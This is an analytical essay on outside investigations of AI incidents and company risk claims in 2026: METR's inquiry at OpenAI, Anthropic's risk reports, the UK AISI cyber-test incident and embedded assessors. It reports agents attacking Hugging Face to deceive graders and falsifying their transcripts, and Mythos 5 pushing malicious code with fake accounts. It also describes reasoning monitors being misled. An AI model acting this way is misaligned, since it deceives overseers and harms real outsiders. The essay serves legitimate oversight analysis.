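OpenAI planned a single visit of about two days, but it invited the researchers back twice. The researchers' main evidence was the agents' transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent reasoned and did. On the second visit they had more time with the same transcripts, and on the third OpenAI gave them a much larger set.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the researchers could conclude |
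|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Nothing with confidence, because they did not know how complete the data were |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but from a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A history of the agents' joint projects, from a little over 90% of activity on the message board |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts partly by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and traced six. After a larger test of its own, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

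On 3 August METR had asked OpenAI for broader data but offered to publish without them, as long as it could describe what was missing. OpenAI initially accepted that offer because collecting everything would take too long. After the tracing exercise, however, OpenAI used a simple search for any agent that had used the board to assemble about 1,200 transcripts. The researchers repeated their test on the enlarged set and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages.

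The extra material changed the report substantially. After the second visit, the researchers were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. On the third visit, they could follow projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents. They also corrected a basic misreading. They had thought a term that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a project phase, but it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments.

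The most important discovery of the third visit was that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, although every case it spotted was a small test. More data and time to follow up both helped the researchers find it after an earlier search for deception had missed it. A report written after the planned two days would probably have left out the falsification.

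Duke University's reviewers also worked from material the institution had selected, but they had no comparable way of knowing what they were missing. METR's researchers could check two sets of records against each other. OpenAI supplied both sets, so the check could not rule out a gap common to both. But Hugging Face, the victim, had investigated the attack using evidence from its own systems and published its findings in July. Its account of when it shut the agents out matches the transcripts, so the basic facts of the break-in do not depend on OpenAI's word.

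### Where the two reports differ

The two reports mostly cover different material. OpenAI's covers security, training and remedies from May to late July, while METR's concentrates on about a week of the agents' behaviour. They agree on much of what they both cover, including that the internal research model drove the attack, that impossible tasks encouraged cheating, and that agents tried much harder to fool automated graders than to fool people.

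OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July OpenAI said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, and its technical report still describes them as looking for solutions online. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answer, so their main aim at Hugging Face was to learn how to trick the scorer.

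The two accounts differ less than they first appear to. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records, though the researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI also acknowledges in its blog post that most of the agents already had the right answer. Even so, METR's version is more worrying, because the agents were trying to deceive whoever or whatever marked the test, which goes beyond stealing an answer key.

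A disagreement about the agents' records is harder to resolve. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it had observed affected the logs "that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it, and guessed that a grader checking the agents' methods would have used similar transcripts. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from the one METR received. OpenAI would need to explain which record it meant, because it now plans to rely more on monitoring what its agents think and do. METR did not find agents falsifying their written reasoning, which is somewhat reassuring.

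OpenAI and METR could have cleared this up before publication if each had seen the other's report. OpenAI read and commented on several drafts of METR's report and used the inquiry to inform its own. METR did not see OpenAI's report until it was published, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside METR's task.

OpenAI's report is the more informative one about training. The company found that cheating had become more common during training runs that contributed to the research model, and that it had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating. These admissions are easy to believe because they embarrass the company, but its reassuring claims need more support. For instance, OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but OpenAI tested this itself after the break-in, and outsiders have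 not seen the details. The monitors it had in July were not running on these evaluations.

Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, and that OpenAI's report was less technical than Hugging Face's. METR provides some of the missing detail, reporting that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one intended method of attack, so the agents were not simply following a careless prompt.

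*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI treated a deep problem as a mostly prosaic one. It also complained that the technical report quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning and no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. The lack of model reasoning matters less, because OpenAI quoted some in its blog post and METR quoted more. Leaving out the employees' reasoning is a serious omission, because readers learn that somebody advised against stopping the test on 27 June, but not what that person knew, whom they consulted or whether anyone disagreed.

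OpenAI was inconsistent about how much blame it accepted. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". Only the blog post's wording admits a mistake. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early warnings, but this is the part of the story in which it has the strongest interest, and no outsider was asked to examine it.

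### Needing to be invited back

METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after future incidents. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

Refusing a fee does not remove this conflict of interest, because the company can still deny the reviewer access next time, and an organisation that studies unreleased AI models needs access for much of its work. Part of METR's motive was public-spirited, since society would lose something if companies stopped inviting investigators, but softening a sentence for that reason has the same effect as softening it for a selfish one. A trust like the one that funds Meta's Oversight Board would not help either, because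 a company can provide several years' funding in advance but cannot give access to models it has not yet built.

METR's disclosure makes its report more trustworthy because readers can allow for the pressure, although they cannot tell which passages it affected. The harshest findings are probably reliable, including that the agents knowingly took part in an attack they recognised as outside their task. Readers should be a little more cautious about favourable judgements, including METR's praise for OpenAI's openness.

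METR said the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations, and there is a strong case for that view. OpenAI let outsiders in during its own investigation, gave them unredacted records of its models' reasoning, made nine researchers available for detailed questions, and twice invited the team back when the data proved incomplete. By contrast, Microsoft's reviewers published nothing under their own name, and Google named only two executives among those who had reviewed LaMDA.

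The inquiry is a much weaker precedent for investigating a company. OpenAI decided whether there would be an inquiry and which dates it would cover, and the agreed terms ruled out asking whether managers had acted responsibly. If other companies copy these terms, the public will learn a lot about what AI agents do but not much about the people in charge of them. METR could not have insisted on more, because OpenAI was free to refuse any inquiry.

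### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

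Both later gave accounts of the reasons. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

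Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also denied leaking information to the news site The Information about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's new Astra model.

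OpenAI rejected this version of events. It said "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

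The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. An employee can raise legitimate safety concerns and break a confidentiality rule in doing so. The Raising Concerns Policy treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct, so whether Korbak broke it depends largely on what OpenAI had authorised him to tell METR. If he shared something without permission, OpenAI could honestly say that it objected to how he had communicated and not to his concerns. But a company that wanted to get rid of troublesome safety researchers could also look for breaches of rules it seldom enforces.

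Outsiders cannot check any of this from the two sides' statements. They would need to see the messages, the rules in force when the three sent them, and the instructions Korbak had received. They would also need to know who ran the investigation, whether the investigators had been involved in the safety disputes, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did similar things. Privacy and employment law may limit what the company can publish about former staff. OpenAI could still let an independent arbitrator read the file in confidence and publish a short conclusion, especially if the three consented.

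In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni took their case to three oversight bodies: the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that staff had previously been free to disagree openly and to draw on outside experts. For example, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. This slightly helps OpenAI's case because it suggests that the company did not routinely punish people for speaking out. But the three argued that the norms were changing and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

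Such fear could weaken future inquiries even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. METR's researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and rely on employees to explain how the company had compiled it. An employee who saw METR's main contact lose his job, and heard that it was for talking to METR, may answer the next investigator's questions more cautiously or consult a lawyer before answering.

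The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI reached new agreements with outside assessors in November, so it did not abandon outside review altogether. But assessors need staff who know what they are allowed to say. OpenAI could settle that before each inquiry by giving employees a written list of what they may share and promising not to discipline anyone who follows it.

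## Outside checks on Anthropic's judgements about its own models

Anthropic publishes long arguments about how likely its Claude models are to cause a catastrophe, and it lets outsiders review some of these arguments. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk from misaligned models had been low in July. A model is misaligned if it does not reliably act as its developers intend or stay within the limits they set. METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of Anthropic's argument for it.

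### How Anthropic produces a risk report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried out the format in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Four people wrote it, and two colleagues and an outside organization, METR, reviewed it. Anthropic published a full report in February 2026 and another, *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August. The August report covers the models the company had by 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It assesses the dangers of misaligned models in positions where they could do great harm, AI that automates research, and AI that helps with chemical or biological weapons.

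The reports are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. Under version 3, Anthropic removes passages from the public edition if they would help people misuse its models, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Anthropic shows the removed text to an internal Stress-Testing Team and some outside reviewers, and asks them whether the cuts were appropriate. Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment section of the August report.

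Under the 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough to release, then shared that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to the company's October 2026 filing to go public. It can also ask for an outside review of a risk report, but had not done so for the August report, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The trust could eventually replace directors who ignored a danger, but only if it learned of the danger. So far it has relied on reviews that the company arranged.

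### The right verdict for the wrong reasons

Anthropic's misalignment argument consists of eight claims. The most important is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around tests and monitoring without anyone noticing. Other claims are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop most of what remained. If a model could hide its misbehaviour, finding little of it in tests would be weak evidence that the model rarely misbehaves. Anthropic lists this possibility among the argument's limitations.

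Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Microsoft's first review had the same weakness.

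The reasons for a verdict matter even when both sides accept it. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model is dangerously misaligned, the safeguards fail, and the model is capable enough to succeed. The overall risk is then the product of the three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it.

| | Company's estimate | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model is dangerously misaligned | 1% | 20% |
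| Safeguards fail to stop it | 10% | 50% |
| Model is capable enough to succeed | 1% | 1% |
| Overall risk | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Overall risk if capability rises to 40% | 0.04% | 4% |

The company and the reviewer would probably both call the present risk low. After a large improvement in capability, the company would still estimate the risk at 1 in 2,500, and the reviewer at 1 in 25. If a model is safe only because its abilities are limited, the verdict no longer applies once a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic was building one. METR's agreement about July therefore gives little reassurance about Anthropic's next models.

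### What the public version left out

The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, because a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But leaving them out made the public version too reassuring on a point that matters to the argument, and an outsider could not have discovered this from the public version alone.

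Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. To its credit, it did neither, and let METR publish criticism of both its argument and its monitoring. The veto still matters, because if a company blocks its worst reviews, the published ones will be more favourable than the full set. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes, mostly to wording and clarity, after Anthropic commented on their draft, and say none of their conclusions changed. Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators more access than this review had.

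The reviewers also described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report. For the pilot a year earlier, Anthropic had given METR drafts and other material, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In October 2026 the reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but they had to assume that the company had described the evidence correctly.

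### Eleven months without the bioweapon filters

Anthropic's August report shows how risky that assumption can be. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

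The February report came out while the filters were off, which its writers did not know. In August, Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic itself seems to have found the gap. Its rating for misalignment also rose, from "very low" to "low", but the August rating covered newer and more capable models, so "very low" could have been right in February. Anthropic also thought the evidence might still support "very low" in August.

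The correction on weapons went against Anthropic's own interest. It embarrassed a company that promotes itself as careful, about ten weeks before the company filed to sell shares to the public. The correction is credible partly because outsiders would have struggled to find the gap. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so the usual records would not have shown the problem. The damage to Anthropic was limited, however, because the revised rating was still "low" and the company had already closed the gap.

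Anthropic's reassurance about the consequences deserves more caution. It had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed, and Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to make a model misbehave, which left 62. If the search worked well, serious misuse was probably rare. Outsiders could test the search by checking a random sample of the conversations, including some that Sonnet 5 had not flagged.

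### Two accounts of a British test

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, noticed data leaving one of its test systems. AISI had been measuring how well AI models could break into a simulated network, and some of the models had acted against real people and organisations instead. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

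AISI published an incident report on 4 August, and on 23 October it and Anthropic released separate analyses of why the model had behaved this way. The basic facts in the two analyses are consistent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs by several models and found that 10 included unsanctioned actions against outsiders. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers only its own model and counts nine affected runs out of 43. Together, the figures imply that the tenth run was by GPT-5.6 Sol.

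Anthropic and UK AISI also agree that the incident was serious. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which is stronger language than companies normally use about their own products. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes "a serious incident" that caused no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It said these conditions did not reflect how customers use Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation.

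*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation to study the causes. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Simple confusion about what was real therefore does not adequately explain the attacks. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

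XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI differ most on why newer Claude models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. In an earlier study of similar incidents, Anthropic had suggested that changes in training helped. AISI found that the newer models attacked less but also said more often that they were in a test. If they behave well because they recognise tests, they may behave worse in ordinary use. Both explanations would produce the same scores, so the scores alone cannot show which one explains the improvement.

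AISI was independent of Anthropic, but it had designed and supervised the test, so it was also reviewing its own conduct. It had an interest in blaming the model, while Anthropic had an interest in blaming the open internet connection. Both resisted the temptation to some extent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI acknowledged its design choices had partly "enabled the behaviour", promised real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar cases. Comparing accounts from two organisations with opposite interests helps to check what the model did. It is less useful for judging whether AISI's managers should have foreseen the danger, because AISI held most of the evidence about its own decisions.

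### Anthropic changes its mind

Anthropic had been less critical of Claude earlier in the summer. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. It also told Congress that the cause was the misconfiguration and not "misaligned goals". The critic Nathan Calvin later put that letter on a list of the company's failings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the letter could have been handled better.

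In September Anthropic withdrew its first explanation, admitting that it had been too confident about Claude's beliefs because it had relied only on the model's own account of them. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Consistent with this, AISI later found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it acknowledged the harm when asked.

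Anthropic's September study also supports METR's doubts about monitoring. It found that new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught it reliably. Anthropic also admitted that its checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

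Outside scrutiny improved the record of these incidents even before METR began investigating them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering files for METR, and discovered a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It might have found the fourth incident anyway, but having to give METR a complete set of records gave it a good reason to check for missing ones.

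Anthropic's agreement with METR on these incidents ran for an initial eight weeks and gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the attacks. It also let employees share confidential information with METR, which could prevent a dispute like the one over Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI.

### Reading an argument and gathering evidence

A reviewer who reads only a company's written case can still catch important mistakes. Anthropic's February risk report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence was mainly a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In May, METR (2026) pointed out that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also noted that AI could speed up research dangerously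 before it automated research completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the verdict based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The verdict stood, and Anthropic planned corrections to the report in response to the review.

Readers of the February report could not have discovered that the bioweapon filters were off, because the people who wrote it believed they were on. Someone had to check the systems directly to find out. Other questions also need fresh investigation, such as whether a monitor catches real attacks, whether a set of transcripts is complete, and whether staff privately doubt what the company has published. Duke's reviewers needed the original patient data for the same reason.

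METR did a much deeper investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, until late October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

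With this access, METR also reviewed what the August report said about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low, so a mistake about the threshold could matter even when the judgement about catastrophe is right.

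Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, and some of those developers may be less careful. But the same information would help an outsider judge whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

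## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would examine its models and safety tests from inside the company. The assessors can tell the public when OpenAI has refused them something. Some of OpenAI's earlier contracts were more restrictive, and even their terms were confidential. But OpenAI still decides what the assessors see, and by early December one of the four, Apollo Research, had complained publicly that it was seeing too little.

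### From pledge to pilot

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works on a company's premises with access to its internal systems. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely, shortly before release. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss risks that depend on a company's practices, such as how it responds when a model does something alarming.

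METR had already tried the idea on a small scale. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the first such assessment was a three-week visit to Anthropic by one METR employee in March 2026, and the second was METR's summer inquiry at OpenAI. In September Dario Amodei went further, saying that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators to verify that AI developers follow their stated safety practices. Charnock and colleagues interpret this as a promise of an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access".

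That phrase is vague, since few employees of a large company can see everything in it. Charnock and colleagues usefully suggest defining it as the access given to employees who do similar risk assessments or to senior alignment researchers.

When OpenAI announced its programme two months later, it said it was fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found this plausible but noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's pledge, and took this as a sign that the company was retreating from it. If the Accord requires less than Altman offered, OpenAI could comply with it without fulfilling his pledge.

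Anthropic's fullest step so far is probably METR's eleven-week study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The study ended in late October, so it must have begun in August, before the pledge. It shows that Anthropic will give outsiders deep access for a limited time and purpose, but it was not the ongoing arrangement Amodei promised.

### What the four will assess

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of AI models).

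| Assessor | Subject | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as OpenAI trains them | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
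| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of the scoring | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |

OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a METR assessment of its monitoring.

These are much larger exercises than METR's summer inquiry, which took 18 person-days on site. Apollo's six people will put in about 500 person-days if they work full time, which should give them more time to read evidence themselves instead of delegating most of the reading to AI models.

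Apollo's assignment also fixes in advance what it has to decide. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation had proposed that assessors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. OpenAI wants something similar. It defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. Apollo will assess four of them:

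1. Training did not encourage models to subvert human control.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke them to try.
3. They have not tried while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

A single clear case could refute the third claim, and neither side can easily change the standard afterwards. But the claims concern the behaviour of models rather than managers. In September OpenAI had also wanted assessors to examine whether its teams followed the conditions in its own safety cases. None of the four organisations has announced an investigation of how staff handled the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, a question METR's inquiry also had to leave out.

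### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions its staff will work under. We can judge these conditions as we would the rules of any body that decides disputed claims.

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Vetting is reasonable for people who will see confidential information, but OpenAI could also use it to keep out a capable critic. Transluce does not mention any plan to disclose rejections.

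Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for computing power and lends the team equipment and desks. As with METR, the wish to be invited back is probably a stronger pressure than this support, especially since Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Transluce's team will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their unedited written reasoning. It will also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. It can run some of its own tests and ask for more material, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Duke University had similar control over the evidence when it withheld a critic's report from its reviewers. Unlike those reviewers, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions,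 although OpenAI may have good reasons for refusing.

OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second category is broad, because almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Transluce otherwise controls the text and can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

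Under a stricter rule for internal-only models, Transluce may study them but cannot publish any results. OpenAI has a commercial reason for this rule, because published results could reveal its unreleased work to competitors. But an internal research model drove the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found the same tendencies in another such model, it could tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but it is unclear whether it could even warn the public that it had found something serious.

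The SSC will receive the unredacted report. This may be the most valuable of these terms, because it gives the committee an account that OpenAI's managers cannot edit. But Transluce mentions no requirement that OpenAI respond publicly to its findings or act on them, so outsiders may never learn what the committee did.

Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC. Transluce can also approach the SSC directly, which gives it a kind of appeal. The committee may well be willing to overrule a cautious lawyer, but everyone who hears the dispute works for OpenAI or helps to govern it.

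Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum working conditions for evaluators. The forum also supports embedded assessments and has outlined what would make them credible. If other assessors also use AEF-1, readers can more easily compare details such as how much access each one had. An assessor can report under AEF-1 even if its conditions fall short of the standard, so readers should check whether Transluce says OpenAI failed to meet any of them.

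### Talking to employees

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI also approves certain employees in advance to talk to the assessors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

An employee therefore cannot raise a concern with Apollo without OpenAI finding out. The rule protects confidential projects, and OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list. But OpenAI introduced the rule about six weeks after dismissing Korbak, METR's technical contact, and staff who remember the dismissal may prefer to keep quiet. Pre-approved employees should be safer than Korbak was, provided OpenAI tells them clearly what they may discuss.

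Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to Apollo's terms as Mowshowitz quotes them.

There are sensible reasons to require OpenAI's formal confirmation of what its staff tell Apollo. An engineer chatting over lunch may be mistaken, and the public can hold the company accountable if a formal statement later proves false. But the requirement suits technical facts better than criticism of the company. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had brushed aside a warning, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and Apollo would need a document or other independent evidence before it could publish the allegation.

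OpenAI's protocols for the programme also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which restrict where people can work for some time after an assignment. Charnock and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods to protect a developer's secrets, presumably by keeping assessors from going straight to a competitor. These periods could also protect the public if they stopped assessors from taking a job at OpenAI soon after reviewing it.

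Disclosure matters because some assessors already know OpenAI well. Apollo has worked with the company to test methods meant to stop models from scheming, which gives it useful experience but also some stake in those methods. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. That suggests Goodfire values its independence. Mowshowitz still thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work, since the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

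### What has changed since 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had published extracts from its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before they published anything. They had to keep the output of unreleased models confidential and, under one extract, the terms of the agreement too. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it let several organisations publish their work. But a tester under such a contract might not have been free to reveal that OpenAI had refused a request, and a reader could not have told a thorough test from a heavily restricted one.

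METR's summer inquiry had already described its scope and stated whether the redactions mattered. Transluce has now published its main terms before starting work, so readers can check later whether OpenAI kept to them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls the right to explain its limits "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the deal. Its agreement also bars OpenAI from seeking redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the confidential evidence behind a conclusion, so readers may have to take some findings on trust.

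Telling readers about a restriction doesn't remove it. If OpenAI withheld the only records that would show a model misbehaving, Apollo could report the refusal but not the misbehaviour. Readers would know to put less weight on a clearance, but they still wouldn't know whether the model was safe.

### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares its terms with what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

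| | Recommended | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of staff doing similar work | A selection agreed with OpenAI |
| Requests for more | Granted unless the company has a specific reason, which it shares with the assessor | OpenAI decides |
| Length | Continuous | Six weeks |
| Public reports | At least one every three months | One |
| Redactions | A narrowly defined right to remove sensitive information | Any non-public information, on request |

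Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Those messages would be an obvious place to look for why somebody advised against stopping the ExploitGym test in June, and interviews months later are a poor substitute. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable.

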